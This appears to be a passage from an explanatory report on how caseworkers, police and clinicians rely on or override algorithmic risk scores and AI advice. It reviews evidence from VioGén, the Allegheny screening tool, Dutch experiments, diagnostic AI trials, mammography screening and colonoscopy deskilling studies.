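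Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers standard questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level. The woman's police protection depends on that level. Officers make occasional discreet checks on women at the lowest levels, while women at the highest levels get an alarm button and much closer protection.

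Officers may raise the risk level if they think the woman is in more danger, but they may not lower it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, quotes officials as saying that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. The figure may be old, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the same percentage to a 2014 study.

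Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the 95% agreement rate that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. But a high agreement rate doesn't prove that officers defer to the algorithm, and some may think a score is too high but be unable to lower it.

Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén from the inside for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas instead reconstructed what it could from outside and interviewed women who had been through the system. Of these women, 80% reported problems with it and only 35% knew their risk score. According to an extract published by the AI Incident Database, the audit also found that officers raise scores less often when they feel overworked. This fits the Polish evidence on time pressure, though Eticas acknowledges that its sample was not representative.

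Spanish officers' reluctance to raise scores matters because women with low scores can still be in danger. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of women scored at "negligible" risk and 14% at "low" risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after an assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk.

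We can't tell from the last figure whether the score is worse than a coin toss without knowing how many women get low scores. Suppose that 80% of all assessed women were in the two lowest levels (an invented figure). The other 20% would then account for 43 of the 98 killings, so each woman in that group would be about three times as likely to be killed as a woman in the two lowest levels. The true difference in danger could be even larger, because women with higher scores also get more protection. The score can therefore help police decide where to send officers first, but a low score is a poor reason to tell a woman that she is safe.

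In January 2025 Spain's Interior Ministry introduced an updated system, VioGén 2, which dropped the "negligible" level, a label that was plainly wrong for about one woman in twelve. But the change doesn't make it easier for a busy officer to raise a score from "low", and officers may come to treat "low" much as they treated "negligible".

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score in child protection since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send the case for investigation. The law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the screener's judgment matters most for other reports, many of which allege neglect.

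The tool searches county records on the family and gives a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. For the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

The county decides which children to remove from their homes, so a model that predicts removal may reflect the county's past decisions rather than which children were in danger. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2020) tested this using hospital records and found that children with high scores were more likely to be treated for injuries. That is reassuring about the scores in general, but some families may still score too high because public agencies hold more records about them.

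For a time, a technical fault made the software calculate some inputs incorrectly, so some of the scores that screeners saw were too high or too low. To find out whether the screeners noticed the bad advice, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both sets.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool's score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. For example, if two reports both displayed a score of 19 but the second should have been 8, screeners would be less likely to follow the score on the second. They were not ignoring the tool, since their decisions had changed when the county introduced it.

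This is some of the best evidence that experienced staff can correct a system in use, because the cases were real and nobody planted the errors. But the study judged the screeners against the recalculated score, not against what happened to the children. The screeners were also well placed to catch this kind of fault. They had heard the caller's allegation and could look up the family's history, so they might see that a high score didn't fit. If the model gave too much weight to something in every family's records, no single case would look odd, and the recalculated score would contain the same mistake.

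*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines this kind of bias in Allegheny County's algorithm. It estimates that if the county had relied on the algorithm alone, it would have investigated a share of reports 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better, because accuracy could still fall, and the study's results on accuracy were more mixed.

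### Does access to a score protect children?

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment with a Colorado tool similar to Allegheny's. Teams of workers there discuss reports and decide which to investigate. Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether a team saw the score, then used hospital records to follow what happened to the children.

Hospital records are a better measure here than the agency's own findings. An agency that investigates more families will find more abuse even if the number of abused children stays the same, whereas a hospital treats a broken arm whether or not anyone investigated the family.

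Giving teams access to the tool reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. The teams' notes suggest that having the score let them pay more attention to other features of the report. If so, the benefit came from combining the score with human judgment, and requiring teams to follow the score might reduce that benefit. The experiment compared teams with and without a score, so it didn't measure how such a requirement would affect children. It also took place in one county, where teams had time to discuss each case.

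### Experiments with Dutch citizens and officials

Caseworkers may follow a score because they trust computers, or because any expert advice would sway them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tried to separate these explanations in three experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In a hypothetical case, participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that could contradict it. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

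| Experiment | Participants | More deference to an algorithm than to an expert? | More deference when advice fits a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | no | not tested |
| 2 | 904 citizens | no | yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | no | no |

In the first result, participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to a human expert, as in Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment. The researchers describe this as finding no automation bias, but it doesn't show that participants gave the algorithm the right weight.

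In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This selective adherence was about as strong for advice from a human expert as for advice from an algorithm.

The selective adherence did not replicate among the civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. This explanation is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the earlier ones in both participants and timing. Civil servants might have resisted the stereotype even without the scandal, or guessed what the researchers were looking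 for. Repeating the experiment now would help test the researchers' explanation, because public attention to the scandal has had years to fade.

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a test of a mock predictive-policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to trust. Officers who rely on a system in this way protect people from its errors when they know better, but the system will seldom change their minds when they are wrong.

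These experiments measure how officials weigh advice when disagreeing with it has no consequences for them. A Polish counsellor who was as sceptical as the civil servants would still have had to type a justification for disagreeing.

### When caseworkers could correct the machine

The three systems differ in how staff can disagree and in what else they know about a case.

| System | What disagreeing requires | How often staff disagree | What else they know |
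|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiles | a typed reason, which the software logs | 0.58% of profiles | what the person says in about five minutes |
| VioGén | raising the level by hand (lowering it isn't allowed) | about 5% of assessments | the woman's account and the police evidence |
| Allegheny | a supervisor's approval, at the highest scores | about a third of the time | the caller's account and the family's records |

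The Allegheny figure, from a 2022 Associated Press report, isn't strictly comparable with the others. The Allegheny score comes with a definite instruction only at the top of the scale, while the Polish software proposed a profile for everyone. Still, the gap between a third and 0.58% is too large to dismiss as a difference in counting.

Access to information that the software doesn't use probably explains part of the difference. A call screener hears the allegation, which the Allegheny model doesn't use, and this gives her a reason to disagree with the score. The Polish counsellor had only a few minutes with each person and spent them filling in the software's questionnaire. She might doubt the formula, but she had little time to learn anything about the person that would justify a different profile.

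The burden of an override depends on who is responsible for it as well as on the number of steps. A supervisor who approves an exception shares responsibility for it, whereas the Polish counsellor who typed a reason put her own name to a change that the ministry could later question. A screener may therefore be more comfortable asking for approval than typing a reason, even though asking looks more burdensome, at least if her supervisor is approachable. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), who interviewed Allegheny's staff, still found that organisational pressures influenced how much staff relied on the tool.

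It also matters in which direction staff can override a score. VioGén lets officers add protection but not remove it, and Allegheny makes it harder to skip an investigation than to start one. Both rules guard against the mistake that would bring the most public blame. Extra protection rarely harms a woman in danger, but an unnecessary child-protection investigation can frighten and humiliate a family, so a rule that favours investigating needs better evidence that the high scores are right.

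With only three systems, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from workload, information or the burden of overriding a score. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits of the people overseeing algorithms and neglected their circumstances. Her study of the Polish system identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological influences on oversight.

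Differences between Polish job offices support her emphasis on circumstances. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer effectively made the decision in many areas, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. All the offices used the same software under the same national law, so the differences must have had another cause, such as local management, staffing or the people each office served. The ministry's software recorded how long interviews lasted and which profiles counsellors changed, so the ministry could have checked whether the same counsellors changed fewer profiles in their busiest weeks.

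## Whether advice improves medical results

The best justification for a hospital requiring its doctors to consult an AI system would be that patients do better. Few studies measure patient outcomes directly. Most measure something earlier, such as doctors' answers on test cases, and leave readers to assume that patients benefit too.

| Outcome | Example | What a positive finding shows | What it leaves open |
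|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy on test cases | doctors diagnose more written cases correctly | the advice can improve judgment | whether doctors use it that way at work |
| adherence to recommended practice | more patients get the tests that a guideline calls for | the advice changes care | whether the change helps anyone |
| detection of disease | screening finds more cancers | the advice helps find disease that doctors would have missed | whether finding it earlier prevents harm |
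| patients' health | fewer patients die or stay ill | the advice helps patients | whether it would do so elsewhere |

Adherence to recommended practice is a process outcome, meaning it measures the care rather than the patient's health. It can improve without making anyone healthier if the recommended care does little good, or if most patients would have recovered anyway. Detection is more closely tied to health, but finding more disease helps only if the disease would have caused harm and earlier treatment works better. Researchers still rely on these measures because deaths and complications are rare and can take years to appear. Studies outside medicine also differ in what they measure. The study of Medicare's WISeR pilot counted procedures, while the Colorado child-protection experiment tracked children's injuries.

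### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. On average, people using AI did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

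The experiments scored their tasks in different units, so the researchers converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The effect size *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. Overall, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is an average of 2.3 points lower. They did better than people working alone, with a *g* of +0.64, or 6.4 points higher on the same test.

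One set of experiments in the analysis shows how both results can be true. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The radiologist in the first section's example also did better with the more accurate program's help than without it, but worse than the program alone.

The relevant comparison depends on the hospital's options. If the law or good sense requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital needs to know whether she does better with the software than without it. The AI's score alone matters if the hospital could let the software handle some cases by itself. The negative result comes from comparing people working with AI against the better of the two alone, so it is not evidence that advice makes doctors worse. This comparison is also demanding, because the researchers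 picked the better of the two after seeing the scores. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher scorer may just have been lucky, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but arithmetic may also contribute, since overriding an adviser is more likely to be a mistake when the adviser is more accurate.

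The effect also depended on the task. Combinations did worse when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as they do with most decision support. They seemed to do better when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that result could be due to chance. Adding explanations or confidence levels to the advice made no significant difference. These are all averages, and results differed greatly between experiments, many of which tested students or online crowd workers.

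Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since published a much larger analysis of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images (2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53). In the 171 results that also included how the AI did alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

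AI agents did nearly all the searching for these papers and extracting of their numbers. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each step, and a second AI found no wrong figures in another 30. Gains over people alone were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so +0.53 may be too high. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the −0.35 to −0.20. Even so, the pattern has persisted with newer and more capable AI.

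Unlike the 2024 analysis, the new one found larger gains when the AI explained its advice. It also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

### Physicians and GPT-4 on written cases

The best-known example in medicine is a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, in which some physicians diagnosed written cases with access to GPT-4 and others without it. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% on average and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

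These physicians gained almost nothing from a model that did much better than they did, so the trial doesn't look like a case of too much deference. Some may have asked the model poor questions, and others may have rejected good answers. But GPT-4's 92% doesn't show that it could replace the physicians, because somebody had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down, which is much of a doctor's work.

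Other studies of written cases have found large gains. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, found that those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model made the correct diagnosis, compared with none of those without it.

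Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 42 orthopedic physicians 40 cases, each of a different rare disease. The physicians diagnosed every case alone, then saw a model's suggestions and diagnosed the same cases again on the same day.

| | Alone | With the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| mid-career physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
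| senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Three of the four models tested scored 90% alone, so even the senior physicians would have done better by copying one of them. No group reviewed the cases twice without AI advice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the second look. A second look is unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points, though, because the physicians couldn't consult any other reference between rounds.

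The students and the orthopedic physicians mostly lacked knowledge, which a language model can supply. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the physicians without GPT-4 could use conventional references, so GPT-4 may have had less to add. Specialists may also gain less on cases in their own field. When Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the radiologists' accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8).

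### Simulated consultations

In a consultation the doctor has to gather the facts herself, and her questions affect what information the AI has. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to the conversation and displays possible diagnoses and further questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. Each consultation used one of 40 deliberately difficult cases, and a computer randomly assigned whether the doctor saw the assistant's suggestions.

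The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it (a gain of 12.3 percentage points, confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

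The assistant also ran in the background when doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could estimate how often doctors would have made its mistakes anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who did not see it. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would therefore have occurred without the advice. The remaining 17 percentage points may be overreliance, although the difference was not statistically significant with so few cases.

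Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, employs at least one of the authors. The comparison also favoured the product, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. Doctors with a search engine and a guideline might have closed part of the gap. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge that they tested performance under difficult conditions and did not estimate how the assistant would perform in a clinic.

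### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a year's internship. Its AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at key points in a visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice the officer may open. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can leave the decision unchanged.

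*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had it reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

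These are process outcomes, and the reviewers judged them from the notes alone. An alert that prompts a clinician to write down something she had already done would improve her rating without changing the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Both makers had a large part in the study. Penda developed the tool and employed several authors. OpenAI funded the research, took part in the analysis and chose the reviewing physicians. Because assignment was random and the reviewers did not know who had the tool, the result is more credible than most company research, but an independent test of patients' health was still needed.

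*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a generative AI decision support tool and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Some authors worked for Penda, but none worked for OpenAI.

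Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without the tool. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but less than 9% of the other.

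The trial therefore did not show that the tool improved patients' health, but it did not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for a pop-up message. The earlier study's results suggest a smaller one. Preventing a treatment error in one visit in 14 amounts to about 72 errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks (an invented figure), the tool would prevent 3.6 failures per 1,000 visits. The two studies are consistent with each other if most errors in primary care do little immediate harm.

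The tool again improved the officers' notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. Other measures of care barely changed. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever or at diagnosing high blood pressure. But they spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents.

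### Good alerts that clinicians ignored

One possible reason for the small effect is that clinicians did not follow the advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases, which must include many of the partial responses.

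This looks much more like underreliance than overreliance. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which evaluated the tool at the same 16 clinics, also found that clinicians ignored many helpful recommendations. In a parallel study, clinicians said they had lost confidence in the tool when its answers did not fit their setting. A small share of bad alerts can therefore do indirect harm by leading people to dismiss the good ones.

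Penda had faced the same problem in the first month of the earlier study, when clinicians who had the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as the model would have shown to clinicians who didn't have it. Managers then coached clinicians and told each one how her rate of unresolved alerts ranked against her colleagues'. Clinicians began resolving more alerts, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives to their trial, which may be another reason the effect they found was small.

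Ranking staff by unresolved alerts creates the kind of pressure that earlier sections described in insurers and job offices. Here the advice was usually good, so the pressure probably improved care. But like any count of overrides, the ranking doesn't distinguish justified rejections from careless ones. If a later version of the model gave worse advice, the ranking would still push clinicians to follow it.

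### A chatbot before the appointment

Patients at large Chinese hospitals often see a specialist without a referral, so the doctor knows almost nothing about them beforehand. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that questions patients before the consultation and sends the specialist a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the consultation.

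Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used the chatbot alone, 28.7% shorter than the 4.41 minutes without it. Patients rated communication with their doctor higher (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44), and specialists rated the reports much more useful for coordinating care (3.69, compared with 1.73).

The chatbot had an easy advantage in the last comparison, because the other patients' reports gave only their age and sex. Patients also spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, which was more time than the specialist saved. That can still be worthwhile if specialists are scarce and patients are waiting anyway. But none of these results concerns health, and a shorter consultation could be more efficient or less thorough.

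Tao and colleagues also checked whether the specialists were copying the chatbot by training a classifier to tell from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used it. The classifier did little better than guessing, which they took as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. It could equally mean that the chatbot's diagnoses and suggested tests made little difference to what doctors did, in which case the main benefit was a quicker account of the patient's history. The researchers had developed the chatbot themselves, and their affiliations included a unit of the technology company Tencent.

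### Cancer screening

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, software that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

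Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found with standard reading, and required 44% less reading work. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and treating those does only harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours that the radiologists missed. Kristina Lång, the trial's senior author, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the rate of interval cancers is a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer.

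*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It did show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, which is what it was designed to test. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, counting interval cancers as missed, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

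For about every seven extra cancers that screening found with AI, there was one fewer interval cancer. Some of the other six might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and regards this as a sign of real benefit. But some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial did not measure deaths.

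Even perfect reading would prevent only some interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the last screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in only 31%. If Swedish cases are similar and the 12% fall is real, AI-supported reading prevented over a third of the interval cancers that a radiologist could have caught.

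The Swedish Cancer Society and other public and charitable bodies funded the trial. Lund University's list of funders does not include ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara.

Software can also improve detection during a colonoscopy by marking possible growths on the live video. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the software raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the first trial's gain came mainly from adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and that neither trial measured whether fewer people got bowel cancer. Many small adenomas never become dangerous, so the benefit to patients is probably smaller than the rise in detection suggests.

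### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals use software to warn staff about patients who may be developing it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, makes one widely used model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when outside researchers tested it on a hospital's own patients, it ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not about 63% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

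The model predicted poorly in that test, which limits how much its alerts can help. The test doesn't show how the alerts affected patients. Staff might have ignored the alerts, or wasted time on false alarms while another patient got sicker.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, in five hospitals. They compared two groups of patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics: those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours and those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group whose alerts were confirmed within three hours.

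The result is promising, but every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it concerns how quickly staff responded, not whether the system saved lives. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or when a patient has obvious sepsis that is easier to treat, and the researchers could adjust only for differences in the records. The system's developers were among the authors. A trial that switched the alerts on in a random half of wards and compared deaths among all patients in the two groups would avoid most of these problems.

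TREWS and Epic's model are different products, and the studies addressed different questions about them. A hospital can't take the lower death rate in one study as evidence for whatever sepsis alert came with its electronic records.

### Why screening has the best results

A radiologist reading a screening mammogram makes one decision, whether to call the woman back, and further tests and two years of follow-up then show whether she was right. The clinical officers in Nairobi treated conditions ranging from fevers to skin complaints, so the researchers had to combine many kinds of failure into a single outcome. Agweyu and colleagues consider the right outcome measure for such a general tool an open question.

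A single question also lets researchers test a threshold in advance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past mammograms and found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A screening program can then decide whether it is acceptable for about one in eight of those cancers to go to a single radiologist. Penda's staff set the threshold for a red alert by adjusting instructions to a language model until clinicians found the alerts useful. That was a sensible way to build the tool, but it doesn't show how many serious errors fall below the threshold.

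Besides advising radiologists, Transpara determined how many of them would read each scan, which saved most of the work. That saving didn't depend on their weighing its advice correctly. This fits the finding in *AutoAnalysis* that people and AI do better when they divide a task.

Sorting the scans can't explain the extra cancers, however, because women with high scores got two readers and the rest got one, while every woman in the other group got two. The extra cancers must have come mainly from radiologists looking harder at scans with high scores, or at the areas the software had marked. MASAI is therefore good evidence that advice can improve detection. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the sorting together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain a hospital would get by adding only the marks to its usual routine.

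Other screening programs use AI without letting it bias the radiologists' first reading. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could refer a scan for discussion even if neither had flagged it. The AI could still influence that discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with the AI as a third reader was better than ordinary double reading.

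*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another trial, in which software picks out women whose mammograms looked clear but who scored in the top 6.9%. Half of those who agree to take part get an MRI scan. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer over 27 months, which reflects women's health much more directly than the number of cancers found.

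MASAI was also far larger than the other trials, so it could detect a smaller effect. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, whereas Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients but could not distinguish that result from chance. If MASAI had enrolled only as many participants as the Nairobi trial, screening would have found about 30 cancers with AI and 23 without, a difference that could have been due to chance.

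## How reliance becomes hard to undo

A hospital can conclude that an AI system does little for its patients and still be unable to drop it. Lock-in occurs when dropping a system is harder than keeping it, even if the system does not help. Staff may have lost the ability to work without the system, or there may be too few of them left to do so. Colleagues and lawyers may expect its use, and its own records may make it look better than it is. Researchers have measured the loss of skill directly, with conflicting results. The evidence for the other mechanisms comes mostly from arithmetic and the history of older technologies.

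### Loss of skill

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine's help. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that in late 2021 installed software for spotting growths during colonoscopies. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the days it was off in the three months after.

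Before they began using the AI software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes may explain the fall in detection. Patients were slightly younger after AI was introduced, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely reduced the fall. Heavier workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including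 those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the study had no data on how long each search took.

Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The clinic with the best initial rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12.1 points, while the two that started at about 22% dropped much less. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%. People who have had an unusually good few months tend to return to their normal level, with or without AI. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it explains the overall fall only if the first period was unusually good for the whole group.

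Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had practised for an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. The distinction matters for lock-in because attention might recover soon after a clinic removes the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining.

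Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of removing AI in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

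| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss remains possible. They gained nothing from the AI while they had it, which suggests that they hadn't relied on it much and so had little to lose. The inexperienced doctors did gain, but they were still learning, and the third phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

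Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors were still using AI on other days. A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a centre that had installed the software in only half of its examination rooms. These doctors also worked both with and without AI, yet their unaided detection did not decline. Those who were good at finding adenomas before the software arrived continued to improve without it, and the others stayed about the same. The study covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But three years of experience might have offset a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an accompanying editorial, also points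 out that the study came from a single centre and that its team included developers of the software.

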